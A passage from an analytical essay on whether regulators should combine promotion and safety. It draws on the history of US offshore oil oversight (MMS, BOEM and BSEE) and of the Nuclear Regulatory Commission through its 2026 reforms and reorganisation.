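Presidents also changed direction. In 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spill, George H. W. Bush banned new drilling off most of the Pacific coast and in the North Atlantic. The Clinton administration wanted regulators to cooperate more with industry and proposed abolishing MMS. MMS survived, and by the mid-1990s it was negotiating rules with companies and winning government awards for its new approach.

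In 1995 Congress passed the Deep Water Royalty Relief Act, which exempted new deepwater leases in much of the Gulf from royalties until they had produced a substantial amount of oil or gas. The average water depth of oil production in the Gulf increased by less than 4 feet a month in the five years before the act and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after it. The act doesn't fit well with the idea that the government wanted drilling for the revenue, because Congress gave up royalties to get more drilling.

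In 2008 George W. Bush lifted the presidential bans on offshore drilling everywhere except in marine sanctuaries. Barack Obama announced a further expansion in the spring of 2010, and less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion he said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Public opinion had moved in the same direction. In April 1990, almost four times as many people told Gallup they would put the environment before economic growth as said they would put growth first. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points.

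*Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, likewise argues that MMS did what Congress wanted and generally did it well. Its main example is Chris Oynes, who ran the agency's Gulf office. In 1998 he won a presidential award for leasing a record number of areas, which brought in $824 million. The award is good evidence of what politicians valued, but advocates of separation could also cite it, because the office Oynes ran issued drilling permits as well.

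### When combining tasks is worthwhile

Carrigan argues from this history that governments should give two jobs to one agency when its staff gain more from working together than they lose through conflicting goals. Under this theory, separating the two jobs within the agency reduces both the gain and the loss. The history of offshore oversight includes examples of each arrangement.

| Jobs | Before 1982 | Inside MMS |
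|---|---|---|
| Collecting revenue and supervising drilling | Same regional offices; royalty collection suffered | Separate divisions; production data did not reach the royalty staff |
| Leasing and supervising drilling | Separate bureaus; disputes and delays | Same division; better coordination, but more risk that development would crowd out safety |

On this account, multiple-purpose regulators may score badly because their work is difficult and every way of organising it has drawbacks. The best structure also depends on how much politicians care about each goal and on what is happening in the industry. A new technology or a change in public opinion can affect both goals in the same way or in opposite ways, which changes what an agency gains or loses by combining them. For example, the move into deep water gave leasing and safety staff more to learn from each other, but made a hasty permit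 more dangerous.

Carrigan's theory defends only some dual mandates. It implies that formally separating revenue from safety would have achieved little at MMS, because the agency had already separated them in practice. Separating leasing from safety would have reduced the conflict more, but it would also have made coordination harder.

### Job moves, resources and expertise

Danielle Brian, POGO's executive director, agreed in testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2010 that MMS had a "conflict of mission" (*The Deepwater Horizon Incident*). POGO had found that MMS sometimes told its auditors to stop work even after they had evidence that companies were underpaying royalties. These auditors reported to officials who were also responsible for leasing. Brian thought similar pressures might have affected the safety inspectors, but her direct evidence was about royalties.

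Brian's main complaint was that MMS was too close to the industry. Randall Luthi, the agency's director under George W. Bush, became president of the National Ocean Industries Association, a trade group for offshore companies, about 14 months after he left. His predecessor there, Tom Fry, had also been an MMS director. Neither move shows that either man favoured the industry while in government, and she acknowledged that Luthi's views at the time were unclear. But an official who hopes for such a job later has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies, even if his agency's only duty is safety.

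Brian wanted to ban officials from regulating companies they had worked for, and to require departing officials to file a public plan listing the work they could not do for a new employer. She also thought discipline could change an agency's culture without reorganisation. In the Gulf, gift-taking seemed to decline after MMS dismissed a regional supervisor who had accepted gifts from a drilling contractor.

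The other main cause, in her view, was that MMS depended on companies for technical knowledge. This dependence helped excuse the movement of staff between government and industry, because people believed the industry knew best. It also let the industry's technical analysis shape the rules. Carrigan describes the same dependence more sympathetically. When drilling moved into deep water, neither MMS nor the companies knew how to drill there, so MMS joined a research project with 16 oil and gas companies and 40 suppliers to develop the technology. Working with the industry was a sensible way to learn, but an agency without enough experts of its own would have had trouble judging the resulting standards.

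Brian therefore asked for enough inspectors, with pay closer to that of the agency's auditors. She suggested looking for new leaders outside the industry and MMS, such as state and tribal auditors frustrated by the agency's weak royalty audits. She also proposed stronger protection for whistleblowers and quarterly public reviews of inspections. These measures could help a combined agency as well as a separate one.

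### What the critics expected from a split

The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* describes a 2011 seminar at which Carrigan doubted that separating revenue collection from regulation would do much to prevent another spill. In his dissertation, he warned that separating leasing from safety would largely restore the arrangement that had caused delays before 1982.

In *Reform in Real Time*, he instead describes the break-up as largely symbolic, with little effect on how the staff worked together. These two criticisms are in tension, because if the staff carried on much as before, the split caused little of the disruption he had feared, though it also brought little benefit.

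Carrigan even sees an advantage in a symbolic reform, because it satisfied the demand for action without tying the government to policies that the public would soon stop supporting. In a Gallup poll a month after the spill began, people who put the environment first led those who put energy production first by 16 points. By March 2011, those who put energy production first led by nine. Carrigan treats the return to earlier opinions as a return to the public's true preferences. But people may have briefly understood a risk they usually ignore, in which case a lasting reform would have served them better.

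Brian expected the split to help if the new bureaus had enough money, staff and expertise. She cited the AEC as a precedent and called the NRC a more effective regulator, though she gave no supporting figures. But she worried that smaller offices would find it hard to attract good people, which could make inspections worse.

These predictions differ in testable ways. If Carrigan is right, offshore oversight should become stricter or looser as political priorities change, however the agencies are organised. If Brian is right, a separate bureau with too few inspectors should do little better than MMS. Advocates of separation would expect a separate safety agency to keep its standards even when politicians want more production.

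### Replies, and two different disputes

Advocates of separation can accept what Carrigan says about the staff and still blame the structure. The accountants in Colorado and the inspectors in Louisiana worked for the same director, who had to ask Congress to fund both. Carrigan admits that his evidence about daily operations doesn't rule out that senior officials were willing to undermine regulation. *Why Agencies Fail* cites reporting by *The New York Times* that the Gulf office's lead engineer had the authority to approve drilling plans. Environmental scientists who wanted changes had to persuade him.

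Carrigan's own budget figures also raise the possibility that revenue collection competed with safety for money. Between 1983 and 1997, the revenue staff grew from 466 to 691, while the offshore division shrank from almost 1,100 to 853. Congress set these budgets, and the opposite trends don't prove that money moved from one to the other. But a director with royalty scandals to fix may have fought less hard for inspectors than the head of a separate safety agency, who would have had no royalty programme to put first.

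Another reply is that politicians can influence an agency more easily if production is one of its goals. If a president wants more drilling, the head of a combined agency can speed up leases and permits and call it part of her job. The head of a safety agency could give in too, but she would have to justify each faster review on safety grounds. The dual mandate would then be one way that political pressure weakened oversight.

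Carrigan's point about timing doesn't refute this reply. An unchanged structure can't explain why priorities changed in the 1990s, but it can affect how far an agency goes along with the change. His data don't confirm the reply either, because there was no separate American offshore safety agency in those years to compare with MMS. Separation might even have made the regulators' funding less secure, since a safety agency brings in little money and the offshore division's budget recovered only after Congress let it use the extra rent for its main work.

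Much of this argument is about why MMS supervised drilling so weakly before 2010. Advocates of separation emphasise the dual mandate, Carrigan political demand, and Brian the industry's influence. Settling that question wouldn't settle whether separation was the right remedy. Brian thought the main causes lay elsewhere but still supported the split. Someone could accept all of Carrigan's history and still want a separate safety agency as protection against the next president who wants more drilling.

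One can also blame the dual mandate and still expect little from the split that Salazar ordered. *Why Agencies Fail* predicted that the split would have little effect, partly because the leasing and safety bureaus would still report to the same official. Carrigan's objection about coordination would apply even if the dual mandate had caused every failure at MMS. The objection depends on how much leasing and safety staff lose by working in different agencies, which is hard to learn from the record of MMS because it kept them together.

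## The nuclear regulator after 1975

The NRC provides the longest test of these predictions, because it has regulated reactors since January 1975. Some critics think it kept favouring the industry after Congress separated regulation from promotion. Others, including the Trump administration, think it became so afraid of accidents that it kept the country from building reactors. Both criticisms could be true, since an agency can be lenient with operating plants and strict with proposed ones.

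### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system but then stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They also saw the water level rising in one tank, concluded that the whole system was too full, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on the physical health of people nearby.

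President Carter asked John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an investigation of the Three Mile Island accident. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the Kemeny Commission reported that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced NRC regulation. It thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC had inherited staff, rules, unfinished licensing cases and old habits from the AEC's regulatory side.

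The investigators also found that the NRC and the industry had missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling when they saw the water level rise. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned his colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The company did not send its customers new instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to interest his superiors in the problems at Davis-Besse, and took them to two of the commissioners shortly before the accident.

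This failure is better evidence of incapacity than of a lingering wish to promote the industry. Telling a few utilities to leave their emergency pumps running would have cost almost nothing. The NRC had no good system for learning from mishaps at working plants. Its reviewers also concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the main subject of the AEC's hearings on emergency cooling, and paid much less attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. Still, a more suspicious agency might have listened to Creswell sooner.

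The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, because it thought nobody was clearly in charge. The administrator's term would not match the president's, but the president could dismiss the administrator at any time. So the most prominent critics of the NRC's leniency did not think its head needed legal protection against dismissal. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more power in 1980.

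### Inspectors at every plant

Until 1978, NRC inspectors mostly visited plants from regional offices. That year the agency began to station some permanently at plants, and after Three Mile Island it extended the practice to every site, normally with at least two inspectors. These resident inspectors live nearby and can enter the control room and most other areas without notice. The NRC moves them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Birnbaum proposed rotation at MMS for the same reason. Even allowing for how much more complicated a reactor is than an oil platform, the NRC could watch its operators far more closely than MMS could.

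The NRC also created an office to study mishaps at working plants. Its first head was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority who had warned about small leaks before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities had to improve their control rooms, emergency plans and operator training, and they set up their own body for peer review. The NRC issued no full-power operating licences for more than a year after the accident.

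According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), Congress and the NRC's own leaders now put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. Utilities complained that detailed rules distracted inspectors from the most important problems, and by the mid-1990s Congress had taken up their complaints. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third. In 2000 the agency adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, under which it rates problems by how much they add to the risk of an accident and inspects the worst-performing reactors more often.

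This pattern fits Carrigan's account. The NRC became stricter after an accident and more accommodating when Congress lost patience, though its formal mandate hardly changed. The plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s, and no American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. The NRC was not solely responsible for this improvement, because shutdowns cost owners money, which gave them their own reason to prevent them, and the companies were also inspecting each other.

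### Davis-Besse again

In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles on top of the reactor vessels, where the control rods enter. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole. The NRC wanted the plants most at risk to look for cracks by the end of the year. Davis-Besse was among them, but its owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then accepted a compromise under which FirstEnergy closed it on 16 February.

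In March workers found a hole about the size of a football in the top of the vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back water at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also thought the staff had come to expect absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law let them close one if they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the finding and defended the staff's judgment. FirstEnergy had made that judgment harder by giving the NRC false information about its earlier inspections. It later paid the NRC a fine of $5.45 million and,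 in 2006, agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The resident inspectors had not caught the problem either. The inspector general reported in 2003 that NRC inspectors had received a company report in 2000 with a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the vessel but had not pursued it.

This is strong evidence that separating regulation from promotion does not remove a regulator's concern for an operator's costs. The NRC earned nothing by keeping Davis-Besse open and had no duty to help FirstEnergy. Congress had created it with safety as its only goal, but after the pressure from Congress in the 1990s, the NRC had made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" another of its main goals.

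Separation still affected what happened afterwards. The AEC's leaders could have defended a delay meant to help a utility as part of their job, but at the NRC the same motive was a scandal, and the chairman had to deny it.

### The argument that the NRC refuses too much

The public and Congress blame a regulator for a meltdown, but hardly anyone blames it for a plant that a company never built. If 80 out of 100 reactor designs are safe, a reviewer who fears only blame might approve 40 of those and none of the unsafe ones. Nobody writes a newspaper story about the 40 safe designs she rejected. She may not even need to reject them, because she can keep asking for more studies until the applicant runs out of money.

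Refusing to license a reactor can also lead to deaths. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *Electricity generation and health* that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing such coal plants with one would prevent roughly 200 deaths a year. The benefit would be smaller if the reactor replaced gas or cleaner coal plants. The people who die because a reactor was refused are as hard to identify as those a careful inspector saves.

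Separation could make this problem worse. An official responsible for both safety and production has some reason to care if a plant never opens, but an official responsible only for safety has no such reason unless her superiors give her one. Separation stops her from sacrificing safety for production, but it also encourages her to demand small gains in safety almost regardless of expense.

*Executive Order 14300*, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to reform the NRC, rests on this argument. He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost. The order is right that other sources of energy carry risks too, which critics of nuclear power often ignore.

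One of its weaker complaints is that the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, drags out reviews to collect more fees. Slow reviews don't make the agency richer, because Congress sets its budget and it has to recover nearly all of that from the industry. Higher hourly charges for one applicant mainly reduce the annual fees that other companies pay. A better complaint would be that officials can ask additional questions at the applicant's expense.

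The order also criticizes the linear no-threshold model of radiation, in which any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Because the model has no safe dose and the NRC requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the regulator has no obvious point at which to stop asking for reductions. At very low doses, any effect is too small to detect among ordinary cancers. The National Academies judged in 2006 that the model fitted the available evidence best, and in 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon it. The White House thinks it irrational to protect people from doses below natural background levels, but the NRC's limits apply to the radiation a plant adds to that background.

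### Why companies stopped building reactors

According to the White House, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Since then, the NRC has authorised far fewer, and only two of those, Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia, have entered commercial operation, in 2023 and 2024. Kennedy Maize, in *NRC future*, objects that the White House's order contains "a lot of historical and technical misinformation".

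The earlier period includes the NRC's first four years, so the figures don't compare the AEC with the NRC. In 1976, for example, the NRC issued the construction permits for the three reactors at Palo Verde, in Arizona. It also allowed more than 40 reactors to start running after Three Mile Island, and construction on most of them had begun in the 1970s.

Utilities had sharply cut their orders for reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until 1973, doubling every ten years. Growth then fell to between 2% and 3%, and at 2.5% demand takes 28 years to double. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only a few a year after 1974, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. They had cancelled dozens before the accident, so neither it nor the rules that followed can have started the decline.

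High interest rates added to the trouble because a utility borrows for years before a reactor earns anything. Banks' prime lending rate passed 20% in 1980. The table shows the final cost, with interest, of a plant on which a company spends $1 billion, spread evenly over construction. The figures are invented, but reactors finished in the early 1970s often took about six years to build, and many finished in the mid-1980s took about 12.

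| Construction time | Cost at 6% interest | Cost at 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.20 billion | $1.43 billion |
| 12 years | $1.45 billion | $2.13 billion |

In this example, doubling the construction time adds $250 million at 6% interest and $700 million at 12%. Regulators caused some of the delays, and high interest made each delay more expensive, so nobody can neatly divide the added cost between regulation and interest rates.

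Safety rules also raised construction costs. Komanoff (1981), in *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of nuclear capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and attributed much of the increase to efforts to make the plants safer. Some of that money went to fixing real weaknesses. The increase began while the AEC was still both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

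From the late 1970s until 2007, no company applied to build a new power reactor, so defenders of the NRC can point out that it had no applications to approve. Critics can reply that companies don't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an application if they expect a long and unpredictable review. That is plausible, but what companies did with the licences they later obtained gives it limited support. The NRC authorised 14 large reactors under its newer licensing system, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle. In 2017 the owners of two others, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. Work on the remaining ten never started in earnest, mainly because natural gas had become cheap while reactors were still expensive.

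NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, provides evidence for both sides. It said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC review, and the review took over three years. Requiring a small company to spend that much will discourage some good ideas. But the NRC approved the design in 2020, and NuScale's first customers still cancelled their project in 2023 after its expected price rose sharply.

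The White House's case is strongest for new kinds of reactor, where a small developer may not survive a slow review. The order's comparison leaves out most of the reasons the country stopped building large plants.

### The benefits of nuclear power return to the mandate

Congress accepted part of the over-caution argument in 2024, when large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act. The law required the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC then rewrote its mission statement for the first time in 35 years. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who helped write the law, said the new statement recognised that nuclear energy benefits the public (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *Chairman Capito Leads First EPW Oversight Hearing of NRC Since 2023*).

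A purely regulatory agency can have a duty not to limit an industry unnecessarily, since any good regulator should avoid useless rules. The order went further by making "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission and requiring the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of more nuclear power in licensing decisions. It also set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity, from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The NRC was to make final decisions on new reactors within 18 months, and limits on its fees would enforce the deadline.

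The law still restricts how far the NRC can weigh these benefits. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what "adequate protection" of the public requires. The NRC may weigh costs and benefits for measures beyond that level, as it did long before Trump's order. But deciding what is adequate takes judgment, and an official who has to consider the nation's need for electricity may judge differently.

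Under Carrigan's distinction between goals and tasks, the NRC has therefore regained a promotional goal but not the AEC's promotional tasks. It doesn't build reactors, pay for them or collect royalties from them. An NRC official learns nothing new from being told to care about nuclear growth, so the agency could face the conflict between goals without the knowledge that usually comes from combining roles.

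Ho Nieh, the NRC's new chairman, told a conference in March 2026 that success meant "shovels in the ground", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). He also stressed safety and said the NRC remained independent. But because construction starts are easy to count, pursuing them could draw effort away from safety work in the way Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

Maria Korsnick, head of the nuclear industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argues that efficient reviews help safety by keeping staff focused on the most important issues. In the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026), she credits the NRC with reviewing new designs at "unprecedented speed" without lowering its standards. Capito had cited the agency's construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming as an example of faster licensing.

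Former chairmen have been more worried. Gregory Jaczko, who led the NRC from 2009 to 2012, compared the 2025 orders to a guillotine for the country's nuclear safety system. Stephen Burns, a later chairman, was more measured in *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), a column reposted by QOSHE. He acknowledged that many of the changes followed bipartisan laws. But he thought the order mainly aimed to reduce regulation and speed up licensing, and noted that it gave the NRC much more work while suggesting that the agency should shrink.

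### The president's power to dismiss commissioners

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The White House gave no specific cause. The 1974 Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and Hanson said his dismissal was contrary to the law.

The Supreme Court changed the law a year later. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six justices ruled that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, even though a statute limits removal to the same three grounds. They reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. Three justices disagreed. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the management of nuclear energy first among the functions that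 Congress and past presidents had kept "at a distance from partisan politics".

The court decided only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a federal law against private parties. The NRC writes binding rules for companies and fines them, so its commissioners have probably lost their protection against removal without cause too. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among the affected agencies without qualification. The justices protected the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case the same day, but they relied on the Federal Reserve's unusual history, which the NRC does not share. They later let the dismissal of a National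 Labor Relations Board member stand, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*.

The ruling weakens the separation of 1974 more than any change to the NRC's mission statement. The president can now dismiss both the Energy Secretary, who promotes reactors, and the commissioners who regulate them. The White House can settle a disagreement between them with a private instruction. A February 2025 order had already required independent agencies to send important rules to the White House budget office for review. According to the National Law Review, the president can now remove a commissioner who refuses to comply.

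By law, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to the same party. Republicans held a 3–2 majority at the start of 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). The limit might not survive a court challenge. Even if it does, a commissioner who can lose her job for dissenting is a weaker check.

The majority answered those who value independence by arguing that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. Domenici's threat to the NRC's budget is a good example. The Kemeny Commission also wanted the president to be able to dismiss the agency's head, but it wanted the agency to favour a safety improvement unless the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. In 2025 the White House gave the NRC nearly the opposite instruction. Whether presidential control makes the NRC stricter depends on what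 the president wants, as Carrigan would expect.

### The NRC in 2026

The NRC reorganised on 15 June 2026. Morgan Lewis's *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) calls the change the most significant since 1987. The plan described in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update* (2026) included an Office of Advanced Reactors and a separate office under a chief reactor inspector. A chief inspector could give safety at existing plants more weight within the agency. But *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reports that internal and public documents also contained proposals to reduce safety and security inspections.

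Staff losses may matter more than the new offices. The budget proposed for fiscal year 2027 would cut the NRC's workforce by 7%, to 2,606 full-time positions. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026), Senator Ed Markey says that one in ten employees had left in a year and a half. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows". These losses could slow licensing as well as weaken oversight. In September, GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on the agency to improve how it assesses its staffing needs, since it expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

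The remaining staff are rewriting most of the agency's regulations. In May 2026 the NRC had 33 sets of rules in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year. Nieh denied that the agency was rushing, saying the staff had discussed many of the ideas for years. In July it proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules, which Nieh said would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. If he is right about which requirements are unnecessary, companies will save money and nobody will be less safe. But outsiders have fewer ways to check whether he is right. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the NRC no longer published all of the commissioners' votes.

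The Senate insisted in 1974 that the regulator have its own source of evidence, and a new NRC rule partly reverses this. Companies applying to the NRC for a commercial licence can now reuse test data and analysis from demonstration reactors sponsored by the Energy and Defense departments. Trump's order told the NRC to consider only the new risks of commercial use, not those the two departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the agency's assurance that its reviews will remain independent and its safety standards unchanged. The agency published guidance for such applications on 23 November, 18 months after Trump signed the order. Reusing good data is sensible, but the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work and wants these reactors to succeed, so NRC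 reviewers will need enough skill and time to question its results.

Another rule, published on 3 November, sets deadlines for disputes over licences. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers. But its staff will no longer have to compile a file of documents for hearings. In 1972, critics of the AEC used internal documents to show that the agency's own experts doubted its cooling criteria.

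On 17 November the NRC moved to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who had advised against the Fermi permit in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would stop reviewing licence renewals, unless the commissioners asked it to, and would end its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research. The NRC expects to save less than $400,000 a year. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, spoke in favour of the rule, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives a significant objection by 17 December.

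## Offshore oversight after 2011, and the reunification of 2026

The offshore split lasted less than 15 years. BSEE, the safety bureau, opened on 1 October 2011, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged it with BOEM, the leasing bureau, on 10 July 2026. No American offshore well blew out on the scale of Macondo in that time, but this is weak evidence that the split worked, because such disasters are rare. If they had happened about once every 40 years under MMS and the risk had not changed, there would still have been a 69% chance of none in the next 15 years. Smaller accidents, the inspectors' work and the findings of outside auditors are better evidence.

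### Accidents and inspections since 2010

BSEE (2025) published yearly figures for 2010 to 2024. The rates below are its counts divided by hours worked, wells started or barrels produced. Serious injuries are those that kept someone off work, restricted their duties or led to a job transfer, excluding the Covid cases that companies reported.

| | 2010 | 2011–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
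| Inspectors (yearly average) | 77 | 120 | 139 | 131 |
| Platforms per inspector | 44 | 23 | 15 | 12 |
| Serious injuries per million hours worked | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Losses of well control per 100 wells started | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Oil spills over 50 barrels per billion barrels produced | 8.5 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The only year of data from before the split is 2010, which is a poor baseline because the Interior Department banned most new deepwater drilling for several months that year after the Macondo blowout.

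BSEE had 126 inspectors in 2024, up from 77 in 2010. The number of platforms fell from 3,389 to 1,413 over that period, so there would have been only 18 per inspector even if staffing had stayed at its 2010 level. Total inspections rose only slightly, and the average per inspector fell from 132 a year to about 89. Inspectors may have become more thorough, or the remaining platforms may have taken longer to inspect.

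The rate of serious injuries fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2015. It then stopped falling, and in 2023 and 2024 it was about a fifth higher than in 2015. Injuries were also falling under MMS, before the split. BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* lists 395 in fiscal year 2007 and 239 in 2009, though these counts are not adjusted for hours worked.

Companies reported 12 work-related deaths to BSEE from 2011 to 2018 and 23 from 2019 to 2024, even though people worked about half as many hours in the later period. About half of the later deaths were outside BSEE's jurisdiction, such as those in a helicopter crash. The death rate within its jurisdiction still doubled, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain the increase. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, also notes that the overall death rate has been high since 2019.

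A loss of well control is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas, which BSEE used to call a blowout. The bureau counted only two in 2010, which makes that year among the safer ones by this measure, even though one of the two was Macondo, the largest marine oil spill in American history. The rate per new well was much higher in 2021–2023, with 14 losses of control for 374 new wells. But some losses of control happen while crews repair or seal old wells, and the number of new wells doesn't reflect how much of that work there was.

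Comparing these figures with the years before the split is harder still, because the official counts disagree. BSEE's current table lists 13 losses of well control for fiscal years 2007–2009, while an older government page, *Incident Statistics and Summaries 1996-2012 ytd*, lists 21 for calendar years 2007–2009. The three-month difference between fiscal and calendar years can't account for the gap. The average under MMS was therefore between four and seven a year, and under the new system it was five a year in 2011–2014, so these figures don't establish whether losses of well control became rarer.

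The record on oil spills is more encouraging. Spills of more than 50 barrels became much less common relative to production, and there were none in 2018, 2019 or 2024. The total volume spilled is less informative because one accident can dominate it. A spill in 2017 released about 16,000 barrels, more than all the other large spills of 2011–2024 combined.

Reported fires rose from 71 in 2017 to 160 in 2024, although the number of platforms fell by a third in those years. Reported gas releases rose from 20 in 2019 to 121 in 2024. Some of this increase probably comes from better reporting, because BSEE clarified in 2019 which incidents companies had to report. The newest entry in BSEE's incident table, which appears to cover 2025, lists 182 fires but no deaths or losses of well control.

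Enforcement is hard to judge from violation counts, because fewer violations could mean safer platforms or more lenient inspectors. On production platforms, inspectors found 61 violations per 100 visits in 2016, 39 in 2018, 59 in 2021 and 25 in 2024. The fall after 2016 and the rise in 2021 coincide with changes of president, as Carrigan would expect. But the low figure for 2024 came under Biden, whose administration was not known for being lenient toward oil companies.

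Fines were small before the split. According to *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, the Interior Department imposed about $18 million in civil penalties in the Gulf between January 2000 and September 2011. That is about $1.5 million a year for the whole industry there, roughly what one drilling operation could cost in a day or two. BSEE officials later told GAO that they issued too few fines to measure whether the fines deterred anyone.

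### Rules that came before the split

Many new safety rules followed Macondo, and most of the important early ones predate BSEE. In June 2010 the department began requiring chief executives to certify that their operations complied with its rules, and outside experts to certify blowout preventers. It also made companies describe how bad a blowout could become. In August it ordered environmental assessments for all deepwater drilling plans, ending the kind of exemption that MMS had given BP. A broader drilling safety rule followed in October. In November the department told companies to show they had equipment to contain a deepwater blowout.

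BOEMRE, the interim body that replaced MMS, also required companies to run safety and environmental management systems for the first time. These are documented programmes for managing risk, which MMS had tried and failed to make compulsory. BOEMRE handled both leasing and safety until October 2011, so separating the two can't have produced these rules. The agency adopted them within months of a disaster that made the public and the president want them.

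The number of inspectors also began to rise early. It already averaged 103 in 2011, when the separate safety bureau existed for only three months. Hiring inspectors takes money, which Congress could have given to a combined agency.

The fall in injuries is very hard to attribute to the split. Safety management systems, extra inspectors and the continuation of an older trend could each explain some of it. Separating leasing from safety is a less likely cause, since many injuries come from falls or lifting accidents that have little to do with lease sales. Rules on blowout preventers and well control are more relevant to disasters, but the figures on losses of well control are too inconsistent to measure the rules' effect.

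BSEE's safety-only mission didn't prevent its well control rule from changing with the presidency. The bureau adopted a stricter rule in 2016, relaxed parts of it in 2019 under Trump and tightened it again in 2023 under Biden. Separation might still have helped protect the rules once public attention moved elsewhere, because nobody knows whether a combined agency would have relaxed them further.

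### What the auditors found

GAO advised Congress in June 2010, a month after Salazar ordered the break-up. Its testimony, *Oil and Gas Management* (Rusco 2010), listed five things an effective safety regulator needs: technical expertise, the ability to carry out reviews and have its findings addressed, the power to enforce rules, public access to its reports, and independence from the bodies it oversees. GAO had developed the list in 2008 for nuclear facilities run by the Department of Energy.

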